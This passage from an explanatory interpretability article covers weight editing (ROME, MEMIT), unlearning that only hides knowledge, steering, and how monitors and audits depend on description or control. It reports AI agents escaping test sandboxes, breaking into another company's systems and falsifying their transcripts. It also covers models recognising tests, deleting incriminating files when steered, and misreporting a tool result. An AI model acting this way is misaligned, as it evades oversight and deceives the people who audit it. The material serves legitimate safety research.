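2. A new value $v^*$. Gradient descent searches for an output of this layer that makes the model answer "Rome", with a penalty for changing what else the model says about the subject.
3. A matrix $C$, the average of $kk^\top$ over a large sample of ordinary text, which records the directions in which keys usually point.

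Writing $W$ for $W_2$, the edited matrix is

$$\hat W = W + e\,g^\top, \qquad e = v^* - Wk^*, \qquad g = \frac{C^{-1}k^*}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}.$$

The vector $e$ is the correction to the layer's output, and $g$ determines how much of it the layer adds for each key. The layer now maps a key $k$ to $Wk + (g^\top k)\,e$. Since $g^\top k^* = 1$, it adds the full correction for the Space Needle's key and outputs $v^*$. The change has rank one because every column of $e\,g^\top$ is a multiple of $e$.

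Many matrices would send $k^*$ to $v^*$. ROME uses the one that changes the outputs for ordinary keys least, in mean square. For each row $\delta_i$ of the change, it minimises $\delta_i^\top C\,\delta_i$ subject to $\delta_i^\top k^* = e_i$, which gives $\delta_i = e_i\,g$.

In an invented layer with two neurons and two outputs, let the first output favour "Seattle" and the second "Rome":

$$W = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad k^* = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad Wk^* = \begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

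"Seattle" wins by 2 to 1. Suppose the search returns $v^* = (2, 4)$. Then $e = (0, 3)$. Because $C^{-1}k^* = (0.25, 1)$ and $k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^* = 1.25$, we get $g = (0.2, 0.8)$ and

$$\hat W = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 3 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 3.4 \end{bmatrix}.$$

| Key | Output before the edit | Output after the edit | Answer |
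|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the Space Needle | (2, 1) | (2, 4) | Changes to "Rome" |
| (1, 0.5), a similar subject | (2, 0.5) | (2, 2.3) | Changes to "Rome" |
| (1, 0), a less similar subject | (2, 0) | (2, 0.6) | Stays "Seattle" |

The first neuron is usually more active than the second, so $C^{-1}$ puts most of the change on the second neuron's weights. Using the identity matrix instead of $C$ would have split the change evenly between the two and raised the mean squared change on ordinary keys from 7.2 to 11.25. Even with $C$, the edit makes the model place one similar building in Rome along with the Space Needle.

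MEMIT, a later method from the same line of research, edits thousands of facts at once by spreading the required correction across several consecutive layers.

### Whether locating a fact helps to edit it

By default, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. That choice is based on causal tracing results averaged over many facts. But results for individual facts vary a lot, and tracing suggests that many are stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, editing layer 6 should work better for facts that tracing places there than for facts it places elsewhere.

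Hase and colleagues ran the first clear test of this prediction. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly from CounterFact, a dataset that supplies a false answer for each fact, and edited each one with ROME at several different layers. Their main measure, the rewrite score, is the share of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieves:

$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(o_{\text{false}})}$$

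An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.97 scores 0.95/0.98, or about 97%. These scores were compared with the normalised tracing effect for the same fact at the same layer.

At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well on the facts that tracing located there. At most other layers, the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

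ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28. Most of the variance explained by the choice of layer must therefore come from the poor results at layer 28, and tracing had little variation left to predict among the other layers. These uniformly high scores are close to being the finding itself, since they show that an editor can insert a false answer almost anywhere in the model, wherever tracing places the true one. They would be a serious flaw if the aim were to measure a weak relationship precisely. Hase and colleagues also report that the result holds for other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets.

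One possible explanation is that tracing and editing differ in what they try to achieve. Tracing starts from a noised subject and restores the true answer, while ROME starts from a clean subject and inserts a false one. Hase and colleagues therefore made up four editing tasks that are closer to tracing in one respect or another:

| Task | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ROME task | Clean | Make a false answer likely |
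| Tracing reversal | Clean | Make the model give the answer it gives after noise |
| Fact erasure | Clean | Make the true answer unlikely |
| Fact amplification | Clean | Make the true answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | Noised | Make the true answer likely |

Fact forcing has the same input, target and objective as tracing, and tracing results did predict how well it worked. But across all four tasks, they explained at most about 3 percentage points more of the variance in success than the choice of layer alone. Even for fact forcing, an editor would do better to ignore the tracing results and always use an early or middle layer.

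Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing a fact and editing it are different problems. Tracing finds where a clean activation carries enough information to bring back the right answer, while editing requires a place where changing the weights can make the model give another answer. These places can easily differ because a layer that contributes nothing to a fact can still add to the residual stream a vector that outweighs everything the other layers contribute. The neuron $d$ in the little network is an extreme case.

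The result therefore shows that a successful edit does not imply that the fact is stored where the edit was made. Middle MLP layers may still help GPT-J recall facts, and tracing may still be right about where information takes effect. A better account of fact recall might also produce better edits by a stricter standard than the rewrite score. That score measures only whether the new answer appears on the edited prompt, which is the easiest part of changing a fact.

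### What happens to the old fact

It is still unclear why these edits work at all. Several parts of a model seem to contribute to recalling the same fact, so even without self-repair, a model with one changed layer should still have many ways to produce the old answer.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, propose that ROME and MEMIT leave the old fact in place but suppress it. On their account, the edited layer writes an unusually strong signal at the subject's position. Attention heads in later layers then attend too much to that signal, which keeps the old fact from reaching the output.

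Holmov and colleagues tested whether edits to different facts share a mechanism by training a single mask to undo them. A mask $K$ is a grid of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix $\hat W$. Multiplying the two entry by entry, $\hat W \odot K$, keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. The training objective favors masks that make the old answer more likely than the new one, remove few weights, and keep the model's outputs close to those of the original model. They trained each mask on 3,000 edits and tested it on edits to other facts of the same ten kinds.

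| Method and model | Weights removed | Unseen edits reversed | Original top answer restored (unseen edits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 (3B) | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 (7B) | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

The percentages of weights refer to one edited layer. A reversal counts as successful if the old answer becomes more likely than the new one. Before masking, this was true for at most 7.2% of edits. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask before editing, the edits' success rate fell from 98% to 38%.

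The mask cannot contain the right answers to facts that were not used to train it, so those answers must come from the rest of the model. This is good evidence that the old facts survive somewhere and that the edits depend heavily on a shared set of weights. But Holmov and colleagues go too far in calling these weights necessary, since 38% of edits succeeded without them.

It is much weaker evidence that edits work by capturing attention. The invented layer with two neurons has no attention heads, yet one mask reverses all of the following edits by setting the second column to zero:

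| Edit | Edited weights | Output | Output with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle: outvote "Seattle" | $\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 3.4 \end{bmatrix}$ | (2, 4) | (2, 0.6) |
| Space Needle: cancel "Seattle" | $\begin{bmatrix} 1.6 & -1.6 \\ 0.2 & 1.8 \end{bmatrix}$ | (0, 2) | (1.6, 0.2) |
| Similar subject: outvote "Seattle" | $\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1.75 & 4.5 \end{bmatrix}$ | (2, 4) | (2, 1.75) |

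The mask works on every edit because $C^{-1}$ concentrates them all on the same neuron, the one that is usually less active. This shared structure comes from ROME's formula and is not evidence of how later layers respond. Something similar could happen in a real model, where $C$ is also the same for every fact.

The edit in the middle row overwrites the fact, removing all of the layer's support for "Seattle" on the Space Needle's key. The edit in the first row only suppresses it, because the support for "Seattle" is still 2 and "Rome" scores higher. ROME's search for $v^*$ doesn't particularly favor either edit, since "Rome" wins by 2 in both. The mask reverses both, so a successful reversal doesn't show which one took place. If a model keeps copies of a fact in several layers, an edit could also overwrite one copy completely, and the others would still bring the old answer back.

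As more direct evidence, Holmov and colleagues report that the mask removes the excess attention in later layers but preserves the MLP pathways, which continue to encode the old fact. However, any working edit would need attention to carry the change from one word to another. In a prompt such as "Marie Curie discovered", the edit takes effect at "Curie" but the model chooses the next word at "discovered". An experimenter could test whether the heads have to attend *more* by running the edited model with its attention weights held at their values from the unedited model. The heads would then read the new content in the old proportions. If the model still gives the new answer, the edit does not depend on drawing extra attention.

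The size of the signal also varies widely. In GPT-2 XL, the original model gave true answers an average probability of 0.045, whereas the ROME-edited model gave the new answers 0.87, which is consistent with a signal that overwhelms everything else. In Llama 3.2, the corresponding averages were about 0.00002 and 0.0002, an eightfold increase but hardly an overwhelming signal.

### Edits that do not carry over

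Suppose we edit a model with ROME or MEMIT to say that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. A person who learned this new fact would also change their answer about the atomic number of the element she discovered, from 88 to 36, but edited models often do not. Holmov and colleagues attribute this to suppression, meaning that the old fact is still in the model, which reaches it by a route the edit does not block when answering the related question.

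The formula for ROME suggests a simpler reason, compatible with theirs. The edit adds $(g^\top k)\,e$ to the layer's output, so it has little effect when $g^\top k$ is small. A question about who discovered radium has a different subject and therefore a different key, so the correction may barely appear. Even when it does appear, $v^*$ was optimized to produce the word "krypton" after particular prompts, which doesn't require that later layers can use the result to work out an atomic number.

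Edited models can also revert to the old answer. Holmov and colleagues cite research in which this happened under adversarial prompts. That research traced the reversion partly to the residual stream at the end of the subject in earlier layers and partly to particular attention heads in later layers. Other research they cite found the opposite error, in which excessive attention to the edited subject corrupts unrelated facts. Both are failures of control, and both can occur even when the edit has a high rewrite score on the original prompt.

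ROME edits also worsen the model's general performance. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 17.8 to 44.5 on average after single ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, and exceeded one million in extreme cases. Applying the mask lowered the average to 25.7. MEMIT edits raised perplexity only from 17.8 to 17.9, but a mask could reverse them almost as often as ROME edits. An edit can therefore leave general performance nearly unchanged and still fail to remove the old fact.

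### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Whether a method removes knowledge or only hides it matters most when the knowledge is dangerous. Unlearning methods train a model to lose certain knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks, while keeping its other abilities. Researchers often test these methods with multiple-choice questions on that subject. If the model scores near 25% on questions with four options, about what guessing would give, it seems to have lost the knowledge.

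The last section described Shone and Dunlap's study of neurons as detectors. They also examined public models that had gone through unlearning on WMDP-cyber, a benchmark of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. The usual test asks a model to choose a letter from A to D, but the researchers compared the probabilities that the model assigns to the text of each answer. By this measure, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning, according to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

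A model can rank a right answer first without having the knowledge if the wrong options are badly written or are less likely text. The best way to check for this would be to compare it with a similar model that never saw the material. But poor wording seems unlikely to help so much here when the same models do badly at choosing letters, and the result fits what the researchers found inside the models. They report that the more general unlearning methods seem to work through something like a backdoor, triggered by text on the forbidden subject. Unlearning isn't proven to have worked in the other nine models either, because a test can miss knowledge that is still there.

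*Erase or Hide?* (2026) similarly reports that widely used unlearning methods create "spurious unlearning neurons", which counteract the target knowledge but leave it in place. This would explain why later training, even for other purposes, can bring so much of it back. The paper proposes a penalty during unlearning that discourages the model from building up this counteracting influence, so that training has to weaken the knowledge itself.

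Actually removing a fact is difficult partly because facts are spread out. In their companion study of how neurons contribute to recall, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took between 44 and 273 neurons, according to 凤凰网. When the researchers disrupted the neurons behind the answer that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. It had lost the fact but kept the information that the answer should be a famous Latin American writer. Removing a fact therefore requires a fairly complete description of where the model stores it, but making another answer appear does not.

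### A weight edit that is also a steering vector

Weight editing can change a model's behavior as well as its stored facts. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of space. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra found the loops and changed 0.016% of the weights. Qwen's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, roughly tripled. Takehi and colleagues present this as a new way to program networks, in which a language model reasons about what the weights compute and rewrites them.

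Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit step by step. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It subtracted the average residual-stream vector of the productive texts from that of the looping ones and scaled the result to length 1, which gave a loop direction $d$. It then changed columns of the output matrix $W$ in the MLPs of layers 15 and 19. Each column $w_j$ is the vector that neuron $j$ writes, and $d^\top w_j$ is how far that vector points towards looping. The edit is

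$$w_j \to w_j - \alpha\,(d^\top w_j)\,d.$$

If a column writes 0.5 along $d$, setting $\alpha = 1$ reduces this to 0, and $\alpha = 6$ turns it into −2.5. Astra tried several versions on practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Practice problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| All columns, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
| All columns, $\alpha = 2$ | 43% |
| All columns, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
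| 64 columns per layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |

Every column changes by a multiple of $d$, so the whole edit to a layer has the form $\Delta W = d\,g^\top$, with $g_j = -\alpha\,(d^\top w_j)$ for the chosen columns and 0 for the others. This is the same form as ROME's update. For neuron activations $h$, the edited layer outputs

$$(W + d\,g^\top)\,h = Wh + (g^\top h)\,d,$$

which is exactly what someone would get by leaving the weights alone and adding the vector $d$ to the layer's output with a dose of $g^\top h$.

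Zhi Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, therefore describe the edit as activation steering whose strength depends on the context. The recipe for $d$ is also the standard one for a steering vector. They improved on Astra's edit by training $g$, which they call a sensing vector, while keeping $d$ fixed. They think Astra's most original choice was to build $d$ from short artificial texts, which worked substantially better than using the model's real attempts at problems. Barry found a smaller advantage for Astra's direction. He chose $g$ by linear programming, so that the edit pushed hard against looping tokens and hardly at all on productive ones. His edit changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's and scored 51.7% on MATH-500 with Astra's direction, compared with 47.8% with a direction from the small model's own output. Astra's edit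 scored 50.9% in the same comparison.

The equivalence is exact because the edit changes only the last matrix of an MLP. For weight updates in general, *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, 2026) derives an approximate equivalence that holds for small changes. It also reports that training weights and activation shifts together often works better than training either alone, so the two are not interchangeable in practice.

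Several details bear on how far the result supports the larger claim about reading and writing weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, points out that Astra repaired the small model by writing Python code, not by looking at raw numbers, and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice material. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, calls the improvement real but notes that it comes from one attempt at each budget. With 25 batches, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%. The edit removed an obstacle to abilities that the Qwen model already had. On Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, Astra raised the score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most.

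The edit also gives some evidence about why that model loops, though less than its success might suggest. Setting $\alpha = 1$ only stops the two layers from writing along $d$, and this raises accuracy from 9% to 33%. That supports the claim that what these layers normally write helps keep the loops going. The further gains come from reversing the contribution and making it several times as large. The unedited layers never do this, so those gains are evidence only about control.

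Interventions can also work outside the loop direction in layers 15 and 19. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned between 140 and 139,750 weights of the same Qwen model, choosing those with the largest gradients. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training concentrated the changes on one neuron activation in each of the first three layers, the one that varies least between inputs. If an activation $h_j$ is nearly constant, changing its weight column by $\Delta w_j$ adds $h_j\,\Delta w_j$ to the output, which is nearly the same vector for every input. Syed confirmed this by adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model, which then matched the accuracy of an edited one.

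In Syed's tests with the longer 32,768-token limit, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and the full-strength gradient edits scored about 46%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength gradient edit scored 62.2%, and the answers used half as many tokens as with Astra's edit alone. Someone who had tried editing only the early layers, or only layers 15 and 19, could have concluded from equally good results that looping starts in the layers they edited.

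## Which safety uses need a description and which need control

A company can apply Astra's edit to stop Qwen from looping without knowing where the loops start, but to prevent loops in its next model, it needs to know the cause. Whether control is enough therefore depends on what claim someone has to defend afterwards and which inputs that claim has to hold for.

### What each use requires

A company that monitors a deployed model needs to claim that its monitor catches most instances of some misconduct without too many false alarms. The monitor can use any signal that reliably accompanies the misconduct, whether or not the model itself uses that signal, so the company may not need to know the mechanism behind the misconduct or be able to control it. But the monitor has to be accurate on real traffic, where misconduct is rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 contains misconduct, and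 the monitor flags 90% of those and 0.1% of the harmless ones. In a million conversations, it will flag 9 of the 10 that contain misconduct and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms will be correct. On a test set with equal numbers of harmless conversations and conversations with misconduct, 99.9% of its alarms would be correct.

Monitors typically fail because their readings stop tracking misconduct, either on new kinds of text or after further training. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach worries that rewarding models for harmless-looking activations would teach them to pass the checks of the tool that reads those activations. Knowing why a reading tracks misconduct can help predict when it will stop, but the main evidence of whether a monitor works is still its error rate on new traffic.

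An incident investigator has to explain why a model did something on one occasion, which is a counterfactual claim about a single run. The best evidence comes from running the same input again without the suspected cause, which requires access to the model. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their closed test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that outside investigators from Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and their message board. The agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The investigators could not query the main model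 involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either.

Henry concludes that nobody examined the model's internals, not that examining them was impossible. That is fair, though existing tools might not have helped much with such long episodes. Without the model, investigators risk settling on an explanation that fits the transcript but that nobody can test. They can also mistake a summary of behaviour for its cause. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes Anthropic's own 2026 incidents to poor operational security and two problems with its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Those two descriptions may be accurate, but they don't explain what inside the models produced the behaviour.

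Before releasing a model, a developer needs to claim that it will rarely misbehave in real use. A low rate of misconduct in tests supports this claim only if the model behaves the same way in both settings, and a model that recognises a test may not. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for this reason, according to a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. An auditor therefore needs to know whether the model treats a scenario as a test, and may also want to change whether it does.

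Correcting behaviour at run time is the clearest case for control. An operator who steers a customer-service model away from insults has to show that insults become rarer, that a prompt would not work better, and that nothing else gets unacceptably worse wherever the steering is active. The operator doesn't need to know how the steering vector works. The typical failure is a side effect in a context that nobody tested, and knowing the mechanism helps mainly by suggesting where to look for such side effects.

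The claim that dangerous knowledge has been removed from a model is much broader, because it means that nobody can recover the knowledge with realistic effort, whether through unusual prompts or retraining. Developers can't test the model's output on every prompt, so they also need a description of where the model keeps the knowledge. Otherwise they may only have hidden it, as seems to have happened in most of the unlearned models that Shone and Dunlap examined.

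Ruling out a hidden aim means claiming that nothing in the model would make it pursue that aim in any situation, including those nobody has thought of. Behavioural tests can find such an aim but can hardly rule it out. If a model acts on it in one situation in 100,000, then 10,000 random tests will miss it about 90% of the time, and a model that recognises tests could avoid detection even more often. In the LessWrong discussion *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment*, one participant argues that test recognition cannot be the main reason for Sonnet 4.5's good results, because some of the tests could easily have been real situations. Another replies that this is weak evidence, since a scheming model would usually do best to misbehave only very rarely. To rule out the aim, an auditor would need a description so nearly complete that no unexplained part of the model could contain it.

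| Use | Claim | Evidence | Inputs it must hold on | Typical failure | Main need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The monitor catches most misconduct with few enough false alarms | Error rates on fresh traffic | Deployment traffic, including new kinds | The reading stops tracking the misconduct | An accurate reading |
| Investigating an incident | This factor caused the action | Reruns without the suspected cause | The incident's input and close variants | An untested story that fits the transcript | Description |
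| Auditing before release | Misconduct will be rare in use | Behaviour in tests the model treats as real | Situations it will meet after release | The model recognises the tests | Often both |
| Correcting at run time | The behaviour becomes rarer without serious side effects | Comparisons with no intervention and with prompting | Every context in which the intervention is active | A side effect in an untested context | Control |
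| Removing knowledge | Nobody can recover it with realistic effort | Attacks, retraining and a search for remaining copies | Any prompt, also after later training | The knowledge is hidden but still there | Both |
| Ruling out a hidden aim | Nothing in the model would make it pursue the aim | A nearly complete description that passes causal tests | All situations | A failed search counts as proof of absence | Description |

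### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 against test recognition

A 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 combined description and control. Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, in which it works for an organisation and gets an opportunity to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence against itself. It misbehaved in none of them, whereas the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11%. But in over 80% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test.

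In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the company explains how its researchers investigated whether this recognition accounted for the good behaviour:

1. They collected 14 vectors that might represent it. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these ten had become more active on misalignment tests during training.
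2. The other four vectors were differences between activations on contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".
3. They steered the model away from one vector at a time, at every token position, and counted both misconduct and remarks about tests.
4. As a baseline, they did the same with ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones.

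| Condition | Honeypots with misconduct |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 without steering | 0% |
| Steered along random features | 0% |
| Steered against most of the 14 vectors | 0–5% |
| Steered against the most effective vectors | up to 8–9% |
| Sonnet 4 without steering | about 11% |

Steering against any of the 14 vectors made remarks about tests much rarer, and the random features had a smaller effect. The random baseline is good evidence that misconduct doesn't result from steering with just any vector of that length. It is a weaker control for the four contrast vectors, because the researchers did not scale these to a common length. They also chose the steering strengths by hand to get the largest visible effects without badly damaging the text, and excluded garbled transcripts.

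The 8% figure also overstates the typical effect because it comes from the best of 14 vectors. If every vector had a true rate of 4% and the results were independent, the best one would still reach 8% or more about half the time.

Steering had smaller effects on other tests. On 50 prompts that offered opportunities to sabotage research, the unsteered model always remarked on the test and never misbehaved. Steering produced misconduct in one or a few cases, whereas Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40%. The model remarked on a test about financial crimes only 10% of the time, and steering never produced misconduct on it.

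In longer conversations run by an auditing model, steering against some vectors increased troubling behaviour clearly more than steering with random features did. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful aims of its own. On the honeypots, steering had a stronger effect on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which sometimes misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic therefore attributes the improvement during training partly to test recognition and partly to better behaviour.

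Without steering, the researchers also checked whether the four features that had grown during training predicted the earlier version's behaviour in 1,000 responses. Among the responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. This is the most direct evidence that the features matter when the model runs normally, but it suggests that they explain only a small part of the variation in misconduct.

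### What the 8% estimates

Let $m(h)$ be the probability of misconduct when the model continues from activation $h$. If we simplify the steering to a single place in the network, the rate an auditor wants and the rate in the experiment are

$$r_{\text{real}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{real use}}\big[m(h(x))\big], \qquad r_{\text{steered}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{honeypots}}\big[m(h(x) - \alpha v)\big].$$

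Honeypots differ from ordinary work first in their inputs, which are full of temptations that are rare in ordinary tasks. If one real task in 10,000 contained an opportunity for misconduct and the model took it 8% of the time, misconduct would occur in 8 tasks per million.

They also differ in the model's internal state. Even for the honeypots, the 8% figure estimates what the model would do in a real situation only if $h(x) - \alpha v$ resembles its state when it believes the same scenario is real. Steering may leave some test recognition in place, which would make the figure too low. The figure could also be too high if steering weakens something useful, such as caution about fraud, which a feature for "fake or suspicious content" could contribute to.

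One of Anthropic's examples gives reason to take this second possibility seriously. The model could delete incriminating files during system maintenance. Without steering, it refused and did not mention a test. When steered away from "testing" and towards "conversation", it did its routine work and deleted the files without any written reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic notes that misconduct without such reasoning is unusual in the unsteered model. The steering may have made the model take every available action, or it may have impaired its reasoning.

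The experiment therefore supports the claim that representations related to testing help keep Sonnet 4.5 from misbehaving on some honeypots. It does not measure how often the model misbehaves in real use, and Anthropic does not claim that it does. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) go further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, writing that the steering revealed a true misalignment rate of roughly 8% and that the model had deliberately chosen the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic points out that strategic deception isn't needed to explain the results, since recognising a test could remind the model of its principles.

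More experiments could show whether the 8% comes from reduced test recognition or from an unusual internal state:

| Experiment | Prediction if steering only removes test recognition | Prediction if it creates an unusual state |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the honeypots until the model takes them for real, without steering | Misconduct in about 8% | Misconduct may stay near 0% |
| Steer on scenarios that the model already takes for real | Little change | Misconduct rises there too |
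| Steer a model trained to misbehave only outside tests | The trained misconduct appears | It stays hidden, or different misconduct appears |

The second experiment seems the easiest. The financial-crimes test comes closest to it and showed no sign of a general loss of restraint, but a model that rarely mentions a test may still recognise it. The third has the advantage that researchers know the right answer in advance. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trains models to act differently in evaluations, and such models could be used here. Researchers could also check whether steering drives later neurons outside their normal ranges, though Liu and Chen found that this check misses unusual combinations of normal values.

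### Reading unspoken test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6

For the first experiment, someone has to know which scenarios the model takes for real, and its silence is not enough. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, present a tool that Anthropic used to look for unspoken recognition before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser (AV) receives a single activation and describes it in up to about 500 tokens of text. The reconstructor (AR) sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error

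$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h))\|^2,$$

and the quality of the reconstruction is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 1 and the NLA gives 0.3, the FVE is 0.7.

Both models start as copies of the model under study. They first train on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, each paired with the activation at the end of the text it summarises. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction, and raises the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. The error formula does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction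 improved.

In one safety test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer called Kyle was going to replace it and that Kyle was having an affair. It didn't blackmail him, and its reasoning didn't mention a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this across many transcripts, the researchers obtained descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in each one and counted the transcript as showing test recognition if at least one description mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. In ordinary coding sessions, 2 of 50 transcripts met it, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

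The percentages depend heavily on how many tokens are checked. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, checking 50 independent descriptions would flag 4.9% of transcripts. On the blackmail test, the measure found less recognition of the test than appeared in the model's written reasoning, partly because a sample of 50 random tokens can easily miss one short remark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

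### How well other evidence supports the readings

Nobody can observe directly whether a model takes a scenario for a test. The researchers therefore checked whether NLA readings changed in the expected direction under three comparisons:

- Evaluations generally gave higher readings than real use.
- On six evaluations, steering towards test recognition raised the readings and steering against it lowered them.
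- On eleven evaluations, rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the readings or left them unchanged, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The steering result is the least informative. The researchers added the vectors at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the verbaliser may partly have been describing the added vector. The rewritten prompts show that the readings depend on how artificial the text looks. For instance, one edit turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a chatty request from someone in a laboratory. But a verbaliser that only recognised exam style would also mention tests less often after that edit. The comparisons are better evidence that the activations contain information about test-like text than that the model concludes it is in a test.

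Other cases had stronger confirmation. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions mentioned the language well before the model switched to it, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found independent evidence in the training data, which included examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

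In another case, a user gave the model an arithmetic problem and asked it to run code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, as did a separate method that estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to the output. The NLA descriptions mentioned deception only at the token of the misreported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive.

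Researchers can also use NLAs to intervene on a model. They edit a description, reconstruct activations from the old and new versions, and steer with the difference. In one experiment, they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token. Steering with the resulting vector made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did, which is evidence that the model uses the information about reward. However, the behaviour itself was fragile and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

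In a similar edit involving a poem, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" altered the rhyme only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect in Opus 4.6. A description can therefore be informative even if editing it gives poor control.

The Opus 4.6 readings and the Sonnet 4.5 steering are used to answer different questions. An auditor can read a model with an NLA without pushing it into an unusual state, but the readings do not show how the model would behave if it did not recognise the test. To study that behaviour without steering, the auditor could rewrite honeypots until the readings show little recognition, then count misconduct.

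### Why a readable explanation can be unfaithful

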